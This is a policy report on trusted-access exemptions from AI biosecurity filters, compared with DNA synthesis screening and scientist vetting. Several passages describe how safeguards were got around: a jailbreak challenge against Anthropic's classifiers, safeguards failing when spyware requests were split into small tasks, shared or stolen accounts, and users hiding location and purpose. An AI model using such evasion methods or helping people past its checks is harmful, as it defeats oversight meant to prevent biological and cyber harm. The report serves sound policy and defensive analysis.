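British researchers have no personal licence to show an AI company, so it would matter to them whether the lab could pass on access to university scientists. If it could, the lab might do the vetting that each company would otherwise do itself. If only the lab's own staff could use the models, researchers elsewhere in the country would still have to apply to each developer. It is also unclear how much of the companies' £200 million is money and how much is use of their models.

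### The terms side by side

The table compares what the developers have disclosed about the current programmes. "Not stated" means the documents described above don't include the information. The last column is based on press reports of Google DeepMind's plan.

| | OpenAI: Special Access | OpenAI: Trusted Access for Biology | OpenAI: GPT-Rosalind | OpenAI: Rosalind Biodefense | Anthropic: Life Sciences Verification | Google DeepMind: UK lab |
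|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Selected institutions with a service agreement | Organizations, through an authorized person | Eligible organizations | Developers and research teams worldwide; selected government partners | Life scientists; access goes to vetted organizations | Not stated |
| What the developer checks | Biosafety and security controls; intended use | Identity, affiliation, authority, purpose; declared insider controls | Eligibility; criteria not stated | Project, public benefit, biosecurity, access controls, team | Not stated | Not stated |
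| What it unlocks | More detail in dual-use areas | Mainline models for approved biology; exact blocks lifted not stated | A specialized model; blocks lifted not stated | The same specialized model, free for developers | Professional life sciences research on Mythos | Gemini and science models, planned |
| What stays blocked | Weaponization and other acute risks | The contract bars unapproved uses; technical blocks not stated | Not stated | Not stated | All other safeguards; limits within biology not stated | Not stated |
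| What it logs | It monitors for abuse; records not stated | Customer oversees access and reports misuse within 24 hours; OpenAI's own records not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Prompts and answers, for 30 days by default | Not stated |
| Who can revoke access | Not stated | OpenAI, at its sole discretion | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated; US export controls have interrupted access | Not stated |
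| How many it has admitted | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | A few named; total not stated | "First participants"; total not stated | Not stated |

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research has the fullest published terms, perhaps because it is a standard contract that many customers sign. It may not be the strictest programme, since Anthropic or the GPT-Rosalind team may ask applicants more searching questions in private. But it is the only one of these programmes that a scientist can prepare for properly.

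The OpenAI contract covers the user's identity, institution, project and later behaviour to some degree. It relies heavily on the institution to declare its own controls, oversee its own users and report its own failures. Of these areas, Anthropic's published information covers behaviour best, through its record-keeping rule. Anthropic has published little about how it assesses applicants.

### Biosafety review or organizational legitimacy

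The developers mainly ask whether an organization is genuine and well run. In their published requirements, they put much less emphasis on whether anyone has reviewed the experiment itself.

The Special Access Program comes closest, since OpenAI considers an institution's biosafety controls, but those controls apply to a laboratory in general. Reyes's university could have excellent containment rooms, trained staff and a working biosafety committee that had never looked at her antiviral study. Trusted Access for Biology Research does not require a biosafety committee's decision or a DURC review. Its contract covers only "institutionally authorized" research, but the university decides what authorization means. OpenAI could ask for a committee's decision as an additional document, but an applicant would not know in advance whether it would.

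The list of materials for Rosalind Biodefense does not mention such a decision either, although applicants must describe how they will work responsibly. Anthropic has not stated what evidence life scientists must supply. In 2025 it examined legitimacy, compliance with its own policies and information security, but not biosafety.

A developer that required an American review certificate from every applicant would turn away many of the people it wanted to admit. Most biologists, including those who work only on computers, will have no such review to show, and foreign applicants may have been reviewed under different rules or not at all.

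These reasons are weaker for a project that has already been through review. If NIH funded Reyes's study, she would already have a risk-mitigation plan that a federal panel had examined. An AI developer could ask to see that plan, and sharing it would take her almost no effort. The developer would then know which experiment the specialists had approved and could notice if her questions moved far beyond it. Without the plan, its staff would have to assess the same risk from a short description, probably with less expertise in influenza than the panel had.

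Developers that ask for evidence of review could also learn something when an applicant has none. An applicant who says she is altering a dangerous virus but has no committee decision should have to explain why. A developer that asks only about her employer would not find out that the decision is missing.

### What is known about how well the vetting works

The programme documents from OpenAI and Anthropic contain no results on how well the companies' vetting works. They do not report how many applicants the companies refused, how often the companies turned away a legitimate scientist, or whether anyone misused an exemption.

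The companies have been much more open about tests of their filters. In one challenge, Anthropic invited people to get round an earlier version of its classifiers and get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who succeeded on the first question, only four got answers to all eight, and they needed about 50 hours on average. That gave outsiders some idea of how much effort an attacker would need to get past the filter. OpenAI has a $50,000 bounty programme that invites vetted applicants to break its biosafety protections, according to Hindustan Times.

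Neither company has described a similar test of its vetting, in which testers would submit applications with invented institutions or false research plans and count how many were approved. In Anthropic's report, the section on how well its safeguards work covers attacks on the classifiers and the company's response to them. The public version is redacted, so Anthropic may have results it has not released. It may also have reason to withhold some details, because describing which false applications succeeded would help future fraudsters, though publishing only the overall failure rate would reveal much less.

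A licensing body can publish a lot about its decisions without exposing individuals. The Federal Select Agent Program, for example, publishes annual figures on approvals, refusals and appeals, which let outsiders see whom it excludes and notice if the pattern changes.

The AI programmes are newer, and Anthropic's enrolled its first biologists only about four months before December 2026. Misuse rates from so few users over so short a time would mean little. Counts of applications, approvals and refusals would already be useful, because they would show whether access was reaching ordinary university laboratories or only a few large institutions. Anthropic gave a figure of this kind for cybersecurity when it extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organizations in over fifteen countries, but it gave none for biology on the same page.

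## What has DNA synthesis shown about exempting legitimate customers?

Marta Reyes may need synthetic DNA as well as an AI model. To test how her antiviral drug attaches to one H5N1 protein, she could order the gene for that protein from a company that makes custom DNA. The company's software would probably flag the order because the gene comes from a regulated virus. Staff would then ask who she is and why she wants the gene, and they could fill the order if her answers satisfied them.

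DNA synthesis companies have filtered orders while letting legitimate scientists through for more than a decade, much longer than AI developers have offered trusted access. Their screening is the closest working precedent for such exemptions.

### The two checks

In the first check, software compares the ordered sequence with DNA from known pathogens and toxins to find what US guidance calls a sequence of concern. HHS's *Companion Guide to Assist in Implementing the Recommendations of the Screening Framework* (2023) starts with sequences associated with select agents or with the Commerce Control List, which identifies goods that may need an export licence.

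Some matches are harmless, since dangerous bacteria share many everyday genes with harmless ones. Under the 2024 federal framework, a company could exempt such a gene if it plainly did not contribute to disease, according to a guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). The company then did not have to verify the customer's legitimacy. This exemption depended only on the DNA, so it was open to any customer. It did not cover regulated viruses, so it would not have helped Reyes.

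The second check covers the customer. Federal guidance recommends screening everyone who orders synthetic DNA, according to *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*, a report from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. If a customer orders a sequence of concern, the company questions her more closely, which is known as follow-up screening. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) says the company works with her to assess whether she has the authority to use the sequence and whether her purpose is legitimate.

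The company might ask Reyes for a description of her experiment, proof that she works at the university, her biosafety committee's approval or evidence of the university's select agent registration. If she worked abroad, the company might also need an export licence. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) reports that some companies ask the customer's biosafety office directly whether she may work with the organism. The office's answer is harder to fake than a document the customer supplies.

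Reyes could also pass the DNA to someone else. The guidance therefore recommends that companies and customers verify every recipient of a sequence of concern and record each transfer, according to ASPR, the HHS office for emergency preparedness.

### Why companies reach different decisions

Companies can treat the same customer differently because US guidance has left much of the judgement to them. Many large companies belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, founded in 2009, whose members follow a common screening protocol. Baum and colleagues cite an estimate that members monitor about 80% of the world's DNA synthesis. But membership is voluntary. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, describes the arrangement as companies agreeing on good behaviour and asking one another to comply.

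A customer often has only a company's word that it screens orders. Eurofins Genomics Blue Heron, for example, has published an attestation that it follows the 2024 framework and promised to update the statement if that changes. Reyes gives NIH the same kind of evidence when she classifies her own project.

It has also been unclear which sequences companies must flag. A stricter phase of the 2024 framework, due on 13 October 2026, would require them to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they do not resemble anything on a government list. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported that by 2 October the government had still not issued the guidance it had promised. Without that guidance, two careful companies could classify the same order differently before either had asked about the customer.

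### SecureDNA's exemption tokens

SecureDNA is a free screening system, run by a foundation in Switzerland, that can replace some of this questioning with a digital certificate. Software at the DNA company cuts an order into short pieces and turns each piece into a code, using several servers that each hold part of a secret key and have no access to the DNA sequence. A database then compares the codes with those of known hazards. The company finds out whether the order contains a hazard without revealing the customer's full sequence, which may be a trade secret, to the database.

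If the system finds a hazard, the customer can present an exemption token, a signed digital file listing the hazards she may order. The SecureDNA Foundation certifies a national biosafety authority, which certifies biosafety officers at universities and companies to sign tokens. An officer can approve a token for one order or for a whole laboratory. For a laboratory token, software extracts the genes and organisms from the laboratory's research registration, and the officer approves the list. The head of the laboratory can then give each member a certificate to use with the token.

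Reyes would need more than a general permission for influenza. The basic influenza A entry covers sequences that mild and dangerous strains share, but not those found only in the dangerous ones. Highly pathogenic bird flu and the 1918 pandemic virus need separate entries, so her biosafety officer could approve H5N1 without giving her access to the 1918 virus. Each entry also covers close relatives and predicted variants of the hazard. For newly designed DNA that isn't in any public database, an officer can approve a set of exact sequences.

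Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, worked out from the source code how the system handles an exempted order:

1. Reyes sends the DNA company her order, her token and a one-time passcode from the security device named in the token.
2. The company's software turns both the order and the token's list of permitted sequences into codes, and sends them to the database with the token and passcode.
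3. The database asks a separate service whether the passcode is valid for that device.
4. The database looks for hazards in the order and checks whether each one is on the token's list.
5. The company receives the result and tells Reyes whether it can make the DNA.

Someone who copied the token would still need the hardware key, which costs $20–30, or an approved online alternative. With a laboratory token, the company must send the DNA to the laboratory's registered address. The system also notifies the head of the laboratory, the biosafety officer and the institution's legal contact of each exempted order, so the biosafety officer might notice an order that made no sense for the project.

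A token has a start date and an end date. Its holder may be able to issue a narrower version with only sequences from the original list. Reyes could use this to give a student access to one gene. The foundation can withdraw a token early by adding it to a list of revoked tokens that it sends to the servers. SecureDNA's staff told Sherman and colleagues that they can also revoke a whole chain of certificates, which would be useful if a biosafety officer had approved people carelessly.

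The analysis also found weaknesses in how parts of the system confirmed each other's identity. SecureDNA fixed the main weakness in version 1.1.0. Its staff said they relied partly on monitoring for unusual behaviour, using software that the outside team had not seen. Outsiders can therefore check much of the design but not how well the monitoring works.

A token verifies Reyes's identity through the device and her institution's approval through the officer's signature. It covers her project only indirectly. Her biosafety committee may have studied the aims of her experiment before approving the registration, but the database receives only the list of permitted DNA. A token for H5N1 would work equally well for her drug study and for an unreviewed experiment on the same genes.

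A token's quality also depends on who signs it. Baum and colleagues suggest that scientists without a local biosafety officer could use a commercial vetting service. This would open the system to small companies and independent laboratories, but the applicants would be paying the service, which might know them only from their paperwork.

SecureDNA launched in late 2022, but the published evidence of its real use covers screening, not exemptions. Baum and colleagues ran the screening on real orders and explained the exemption tokens through examples. Sherman and colleagues studied the code and a local copy of the system. The tokens are a detailed, working design, but no one has yet shown that biosafety officers will issue them promptly and refuse them when they should.

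### How well do the checks work?

The best figures concern the first check. Baum and colleagues used SecureDNA to screen more than 150,000 genes and shorter pieces of DNA that companies in the United States, Europe and China had made for customers. It would have denied 0.41% of the genes and flagged but allowed another 0.91%. The team estimated that fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide would initially be denied.

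They counted none of the denials as random false alarms, because every denied gene was closely related to a known hazard. But the companies had already made these genes, presumably for customers they considered legitimate. As with AI classifiers, a more accurate filter would therefore not remove the need for exemptions.

SecureDNA's own developers ran this test, and a low false-alarm rate does not show how many hazards a system misses. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a benchmark in which AI systems beat the median expert on tasks that included getting past such screening.

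There is much less public evidence about the second check, and it comes mainly from companies' descriptions of their own practice. A survey could count the companies that check their customers, but the companies' answers would not show whether an impostor could get through or how often a company turned away an honest scientist from a little-known institution. Measuring those errors would require test applicants, as it would for AI developers' vetting.

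Even the targets for improvement barely address such errors. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out what the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio hopes to see by 2030. More than 80% of companies that supply synthetic DNA or the machines that make it should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. Legitimate customers should still be able to buy DNA cheaply and easily. A company could meet all these targets even if its customer screening relied on questions that a competent liar could answer.

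### Cost and competition

DNA companies acknowledge that screening is a burden. Gammack writes that it costs money, delays some orders and occasionally forces a company to turn away a sale. Baum and colleagues note that the relative cost of having people review orders is rising as the volume of DNA grows. An automatic token could reduce that cost for repeat customers, since staff would not have to investigate the same laboratory each time it ordered a gene from the same virus.

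The main commercial complaint is that a company that skips screening can deliver faster and charge less, and may win an order that a careful company has held back to ask questions. Gammack therefore wants Congress to make screening compulsory for everyone. Major US companies have endorsed legislation that would cover the whole national market.

The companies' support for binding screening rules is evidence that the industry can operate under them, but companies that already pay for screening would also benefit if their rivals had to pay for it. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture among the risks, meaning that the industry could gain too much influence over its own rules. A requirement that large companies can easily meet might exclude a small competitor without making anyone safer.

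### The law in late 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced the 2024 framework with the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. The revision had been due 15 months earlier under Executive Order 14292, which also paused dangerous gain-of-function research. The new policy takes full effect in October 2027, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's analysis *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

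Scientists who receive federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must:

- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the individual letters of DNA or RNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
- verify its customers;
- report flagged orders;
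- keep records for at least eight years.

NIST will write the standards for screening and verification and test both the software and the suppliers. If those tests include customer checks and NIST publishes the results, they could provide some of the missing evidence about how well companies recognize legitimate customers. Screening services will also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. If the reports must include orders that a supplier later clears, scientists who study regulated pathogens could appear in them because of their ordinary work.

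As under the July policy on hazardous research, a researcher who commits a violation can lose her federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against her whole institution. Reyes's university would therefore have a strong reason to check where its laboratories buy their DNA.

Experts have welcomed the policy with reservations. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal Science, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford University calling the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but Endy doubts that NIST will have enough money for the work it must do in a short time. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, one of SecureDNA's designers, expects a large increase in work for biosafety officers. This could also slow exemptions, because SecureDNA's tokens depend on the same officers.

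Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy covers only newly sold benchtop machines. Manufacturers may offer to exchange or buy back older ones but do not have to. A new machine must block any job that a verified screening service has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use.

Privately funded buyers fall outside the policy. A supplier that serves both federal grantees and private customers may screen everyone, but one with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Two bills in Congress would go further. Senator Tom Cotton introduced one, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026, on 29 January. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make DNA suppliers screen their orders and customers, and would set up a place at NIST for testing biosecurity tools, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal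 Biotechnology Security Framework*.

Neither this bill nor its House counterpart had become law by mid-November. NTI wants Congress to combine them and pass the result early in the session that begins in January 2027. A law would also be harder to reverse than the White House policy, which a future administration could revise on its own.

The British government published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of a planned Biotech Act. Hopkins argues that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign companies would have to comply in order to sell to US buyers. The November policy gives this incentive only to suppliers that want federally funded customers.

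### What carries over to AI

An AI developer could adopt many of the controls around SecureDNA's tokens, since they do not depend on the product being DNA. A biosafety officer could sign a permission that names the user and her laboratory, requires a security device and expires on a fixed date, and the developer could revoke it. The developer could also phone the biosafety office, as some DNA companies do, before approving a scientist whose work it did not understand.

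The list of permitted sequences is harder to adapt to AI models. Reyes's DNA order is complete before the company decides, so software can compare all of it with her token. Her questions to an AI model aren't fixed in advance. She might first ask how her drug attaches to a viral protein, and later ask which changes would make the virus resistant to it. Both questions could belong to her approved study, and a permission that simply named H5N1 would allow both, but the second could also help someone who wanted a resistant virus.

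Some requests to AI models do resemble DNA orders. If Reyes asks a model to design a protein, software can compare the resulting sequence with known hazards before she receives it. Baum and colleagues also suggest that developers of protein design tools log hazardous designs, so that DNA companies can recognize any that somebody tries to order. But comparison with known hazards works less well on new designs, and it can't screen advice about how to carry out an experiment.

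Another difference is that a DNA company can hold an order for a few days while it makes enquiries, whereas an AI model answers in seconds. An AI developer must therefore settle most questions about a user before the conversation starts or interrupt the user's work to ask them.

Exempted use of an AI model is also harder to review afterwards. SecureDNA can notify a biosafety officer of every exempted order because there are few of them and each one names a known hazard. A laboratory might exchange thousands of messages a month with an AI model, too many for an officer to read. The developer would have to choose which ones to send, using the same kind of classifier whose mistakes made the exemption necessary.

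## What can a verifier establish about a scientist, and what can it not?

Anyone who exempts Marta Reyes from a filter relies on evidence about four things: who she is, which institution is responsible for her, what her project is, and how she behaves after the exemption. The evidence of her identity is the strongest, but no document directly shows what she intends to do with the answers.

### Identity

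Reyes can show a passport, answer a call to her office number and log in with a security key that her biosafety officer gave her. Together these make it hard for a stranger to pose as her. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) recommends that developers of AI tools for biological design adopt "know your customer" (KYC) checks, which banks must carry out to establish who a customer is and to watch for suspicious behaviour. A developer can also compare Reyes's name with the government lists the paper recommends, those of people under sanctions, terrorist organizations and people convicted under biological weapons laws. These lists are objective, but they cover only those whom a government has already identified.

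An identity check establishes who opened an account, but someone else may be using it. Reyes's students might borrow her login because applying for their own would take weeks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on eight months of abuse of its Claude models, describes one account that more than a dozen unrelated customers used for different purposes, exchanging tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Those models were publicly available, but people could also share an exempted account unless each of them needed a personal key.

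Thieves can also take over an account after its owner has passed every check. In a cybercrime case in the same report, an attacker spent about three weeks attacking other organizations with an access key stolen from a victim of an earlier break-in. A background check on the key's owner would not have prevented this.

### Institution

Reyes's university can confirm that she works there and that it has a biosafety committee. Feldman and colleagues propose that each developer keep a list of institutions it trusts, based on signals such as a biosafety committee, federal funding and a record of following the rules. The developer would set a higher standard for more dangerous tools. They argue that a university has hired, trained and supervised its researchers, so it can judge them better than a software company that sees only their requests.

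The university's word is more reliable on whether Reyes works there than on whether she is trustworthy. Its personnel office has little reason to lie about her employment. Her trustworthiness is a matter of judgement, and the university benefits if she gets access, just as it benefits from a grant when it certifies her project to NIH. To counter this incentive, Feldman and colleagues propose that an institution lose access for everyone if it repeatedly vouches for people who misuse a tool. The threat works only if the misuse is discovered and the developer is willing to cut off hundreds of honest colleagues.

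Feldman and colleagues concede that a well-resourced state could set up a front institution, but note that banks have found ways to expose criminals who hide behind complicated company ownership. A research institute with real laboratories and publications would be harder to expose than a shell company, because most of what it claims about itself would be true. A genuine institution can also employ someone dangerous. The man the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, for example, had worked for the US Army for decades.

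### Project

The best evidence about a project is a decision by people who have examined it, such as Reyes's biosafety committee or the federal panel, but that decision covers only what she planned at the time of approval. Legitimate projects often change afterward, as the hundreds of amendments to select agent registrations in 2024 show. A developer that treated every departure from the plan as a warning sign would mostly be investigating ordinary science.

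Feldman and colleagues propose comparing what users say they are doing with what they produce. If a researcher who has declared a flu vaccine project designs something that resembles a viral protein, a reviewer can see why and let her continue. If someone who said he was studying mitochondria produced the same design, he would need to explain it.

This comparison catches users whose questions fall outside their stated field. It would not catch a malicious virologist who had declared the same drug study as Reyes, because that study is a good reason to ask how H5N1 becomes resistant. Someone planning an attack would probably choose a project description that covered the questions he wanted to ask.

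Dangerous work can also consist of steps that each look harmless. In an example Anthropic gives from outside biology, a Russian buyer who was probably obtaining goods for defence customers asked for help with price quotes, supplier searches and tender documents, all of which an ordinary purchasing clerk might need. In another case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from someone developing spyware, but the safeguards were less consistent when the work was split into smaller tasks.

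Biologists do many of the same routine tasks, such as analysing sequence data and working out how many animals a study needs, whatever their project. A reviewer could recognize a dangerous project only by seeing the tasks together and knowing enough biology to tell what the combined work would achieve.

### Conduct

Records of what a user asked are stronger evidence than a statement of what she planned to ask, and they can also show how far a project has progressed. Anthropic could tell from one researcher's messages that a bird flu project was at a very early stage, and from the shared data that the group probably had samples of the virus.

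But a developer sees only the part of a project that passes through its own model, not what happens in the laboratory or what the user asks elsewhere. In their BioTIER study, Marshall and colleagues warn that someone could collect from several models what no single one would supply. Each developer would then have only part of the record.

Nor does a complete record establish a motive, since Reyes and an attacker may ask the same questions about resistance.

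A verifier might not learn the purpose of a scientist's research even if the scientist answers honestly. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet organization whose ultimate aim was to produce biological weapons. Most of its thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive science because nobody had told them the overall goal. If a verifier had questioned one of them, the researcher could have truthfully described a harmless project.

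### Anthropic's five cases

In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which apparently real scientists had used Claude for work that could also support a biological weapon. The company knew of no other firm that had published such evidence about its own customers. It withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries because identifying them could expose them to harm, and it did not claim that any of them intended to hurt anyone.

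| Work | Possible benefit | Possible danger | What the biology classifier did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant application on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | Vaccines and treatments | A virus that spreads more easily or evades immunity | Blocked the original requests |
| Planning bird flu experiments | Earlier recognition of pandemic strains | A strain adapted to mammals | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
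| Grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox and mpox | Weakened viruses | Knowledge of how these viruses evade immunity | Allowed the work |
| Atlas of animal venom toxins | Painkillers and antidepressants | Paralysing compounds | Largely allowed the work |
| Redesigning toxins by computer | New therapies | New toxic agents | Largely allowed the work |

The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but Anthropic judged that the older models had mainly given clerical help with data analysis and study design. In the orthopoxvirus case, the much stronger Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experiments and statistics.

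Anthropic could not determine the purpose of the work because every project had a plausible medical use. The orthopoxvirus application, for example, was about a gene whose removal weakens a virus. That finding could help someone make a safer virus, but an attacker would also learn from it which gene to preserve. The classifier did not stop the toxin projects because Anthropic had built it to keep novices away from known weapons, and the people running these projects were experts working on new compounds.

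The chikungunya case first drew attention because the classifier blocked the requests. Anthropic investigated further because the application presented the researchers as civilians, although the work was planned for a military institute. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz of the New York Times quotes Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence: "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." Anthropic told the newspaper that it had erred on the side of caution because missing a malicious project could have severe consequences.

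In all five cases, the users also hid their location and the purpose of their work. Anthropic does not offer Claude in certain countries, so it could ban people for breaking that rule without deciding what their research was for. It gave this violation as the reason for the bans in both toxin cases. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes the deciding factor more broadly, as the combination of sensitive research and concealment.

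People connected with the chikungunya project regained access within days of the bans, and Claude later helped edit the project's research outputs. Anthropic inferred from those drafts that the research had gone beyond a funding proposal.

Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot reliably identify intent in highly technical fields, and that it can safely offer its most advanced biology capabilities only through programmes for trusted users. This conclusion favours a product that Anthropic was already launching, though Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who reviewed the report before publication, also wants to restrict such models to trusted researchers. Reviewers in a trusted-access programme would face the same uncertainty about purpose, but they would have more documents to go on, and applicants would have agreed to identify themselves.

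### Did Anthropic cut off legitimate researchers?

Anthropic's wording is inconsistent. The introduction to its report describes all the operations it covers as attempts at malicious activity, but the biology section makes no such claim about the five groups of scientists. Some coverage omitted this distinction. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, applied "malicious activity" to all five biology cases, and Weber called them examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI.

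Other scientists thought the company was too dramatic. Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, told *Science* that many of the experiments, if not all, were basic biology, according to the Greek article *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;* from Dnews. The article adds that virologists often study mutations already found in nature, sometimes by putting them in a harmless stand-in virus. Andersen also worried that a company could decide on its own that a line of research was dangerous and "just shut it down".

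In *Anthropic Park*, Wain-Hobson read the chikungunya description the opposite way, arguing that such work cannot produce anything useful and that the only reason to do it today is to threaten or harm people. This is too strong, since Anthropic says that similar research could lead to better vaccines. But two experienced virologists disagreed about the project's purpose, so a developer could not settle such cases just by hiring a virologist.

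Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, said it was not possible to determine what connection, if any, the research had to a weapons programme. He would want to see the researchers' publications, their institution's affiliations, their funding and any evidence that the country has such a programme. An applicant could supply most of this, but the evidence about the country would usually have to come from an intelligence agency.

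Wain-Hobson replies in *Anthropic Park 2* that nobody could make those checks because the users had hidden who they were, which he does not expect conscientious researchers to do. His point about the checks is fair, but scientists in a country that Anthropic does not serve could not have got access if they had said where they were.

Hiding a location is probably not strong evidence of bad intent because, judging by Anthropic's own figures, honest scientists often do it. The company examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Those scientists had presumably got round the same location restriction. Hiding the purpose of the work is more suspicious, but an honest scientist might do that too if a filter kept blocking harmless questions.

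Anthropic may well therefore have cut off people whose institutions considered their research legitimate. The research could still have been unsafe. Wain-Hobson points out that the US government would not fund the chikungunya project under its July 2026 policy, which applies regardless of the researcher's motives.

### An illustrative example

The numbers in this example are invented, because nobody has published real ones. Suppose that 100,000 scientists apply for exemptions and 10 of them are malicious. The developer's vetting stops 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of the others:

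| | Malicious | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 10 | 99,990 |
| Refused | 9 | about 5,000 |
| Admitted | 1 | about 95,000 |

The system admits only one malicious user among about 95,000 people, but it refuses about 5,000 legitimate scientists to stop nine attackers, or more than 550 for each one. Over 99.8% of the people it turns away are harmless, so a developer can infer very little about someone from a refusal. A developer that shared the names of people it refused with other companies would mostly hurt honest researchers.

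Stricter vetting would make this imbalance worse. If the developer rejected 99% of malicious applicants and 20% of legitimate ones, the expected number of attackers admitted would fall from one to 0.1, but the developer would refuse about 15,000 more legitimate scientists.

Thieves could also take over accounts that passed vetting. If they stole 0.1% of the admitted accounts each year, they would have about 95. Few thieves would want to use an account for biology, and the one in Anthropic's cybercrime case used the stolen key for more hacking. But if one of the 95 thieves wanted to make a weapon, theft would add as many malicious users in a year as the vetting had let through. In that case, giving every user a security key might reduce the risk about as much as a tougher application process, without refusing anyone.

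The example also treats applicants as independent of one another. If the one malicious applicant that is approved is a front institution that vouches for 20 employees, the developer has admitted 20 malicious users with one mistake.

### When is an exemption worth granting?

Exempting scientists is worthwhile if the benefits exceed the expected harm:

total benefit to legitimate users > malicious users admitted × added chance of catastrophe per malicious user × loss from a catastrophe

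Both sides of the comparison count only what the exemption adds. The benefit is how much better the exempted model serves Reyes than the restricted one would. The added chance is how much more likely a malicious user is to cause a catastrophe with the exemption than with the other tools available without it.

Suppose that each legitimate user gains $1,000 a year from the exemption and that a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. These figures are also invented. The 95,000 legitimate users in the example gain about $95 million a year between them. With one malicious user admitted, the exemptions are worthwhile as long as that user's added chance of causing a catastrophe in that year is below about 1 in 105,000. Changing one assumption at a time moves this limit:

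| Assumption | Highest acceptable added chance per malicious user |
|---|---|
| Starting values | 1 in 105,000 |
| Each legitimate user gains $10,000 | 1 in 10,500 |
| A catastrophe costs $100 trillion | 1 in 1,050,000 |
| Vetting stops only half of the malicious applicants | 1 in 530,000 |
| One account thief a year is also malicious | 1 in 210,000 |
| The developer admits everyone who applies | 1 in 1,000,000 |

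In the last row, vetting raises the acceptable danger from each malicious user about tenfold and gives up only 5% of the benefit. Licensed exemptions make sense in this example if the added chance is between about 1 in 18 million and 1 in 105,000. If it were lower, the developer would do better to admit everyone, because refusing 5,000 legitimate scientists loses $5 million a year, which would exceed the harm that vetting prevents. If it were higher, the developer should admit nobody.

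Nobody knows who benefits most from AI assistance. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues did not rule out a moderate benefit for beginners, and it did not test experts. The virologist Marc Eloit, formerly of the Institut Pasteur, said he had seen nothing in Anthropic's examples that scientists could not have done without AI, but he thought AI would make such methods accessible to more people and might suggest new ways to make viruses more harmful. RAND notes that biological design tools have usually needed an expert to operate them and that AI agents may remove this need, but few researchers have tested how well agents use such tools.

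Vetting is good at excluding people with no training, laboratory or employer, who would be least able to use what they learned. An attacker who passes is more likely to be a trained scientist with equipment, so stopping 90% of malicious applicants may remove much less than 90% of the danger.

The number of malicious applicants is just as uncertain. The select agent programme's record is a poor guide to it, because the programme covers far fewer people than the example and an exemption valuable to attackers might attract more of them than a laboratory job does. Neither the AI developers nor Feldman and colleagues give error rates for vetting.

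A developer could study the benefit of an exemption by measuring how much faster exempted scientists finish their work. The possible loss is harder to bound, because if someone values the harm from a pandemic at hundreds of trillions of dollars, the decision depends on differences in probability too small for any trial to measure.

An anonymous biologist in Cremieux objects to this kind of reasoning. The biologist argues that restrictions should rest on data and careful study, since anyone can imagine a catastrophe, and that they would delay access by less than a year because of rival Chinese models. Attackers and honest scientists can both use those models, which reduces both the added chance of catastrophe and the benefit of an exemption. Whether exemptions become more or less worthwhile depends on which of the two falls faster.

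### Why vetting does not replace monitoring

Vetting happens before access, so it can stop an impostor or a person on a sanctions list from getting any restricted answers. It cannot detect anything that happens later, such as a theft, a change of project or a change of mind. Monitoring can detect some of these, but usually only after the user has read at least a few answers.

Identity checks and monitoring also make each other more useful. Feldman and colleagues point out that a developer who checks identities but never looks at later use will miss gradual misuse, while one who monitors unidentified accounts may see misuse without knowing who is responsible. Anthropic had the second problem with the chikungunya project. It saw enough to ban the accounts, but people connected with the work soon returned under new identities.

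Monitoring also produces errors, and because attackers are rare, false alarms can far outnumber real detections. Suppose that monitoring catches half of the malicious users in the illustrative example and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones each year. Reviewers would then investigate about 950 honest scientists and have an even chance of catching the one attacker.

Such a mistake can do much less harm than a wrongful refusal, as long as a flag leads to a question rather than an automatic ban. Feldman and colleagues want a person to review the evidence before a developer suspends anyone. If Reyes's questions about resistance were flagged, a reviewer with her approved plan could clear her within the day. Monitoring doesn't help the 5,000 scientists refused during vetting, though a developer that trusted its monitoring might refuse fewer.

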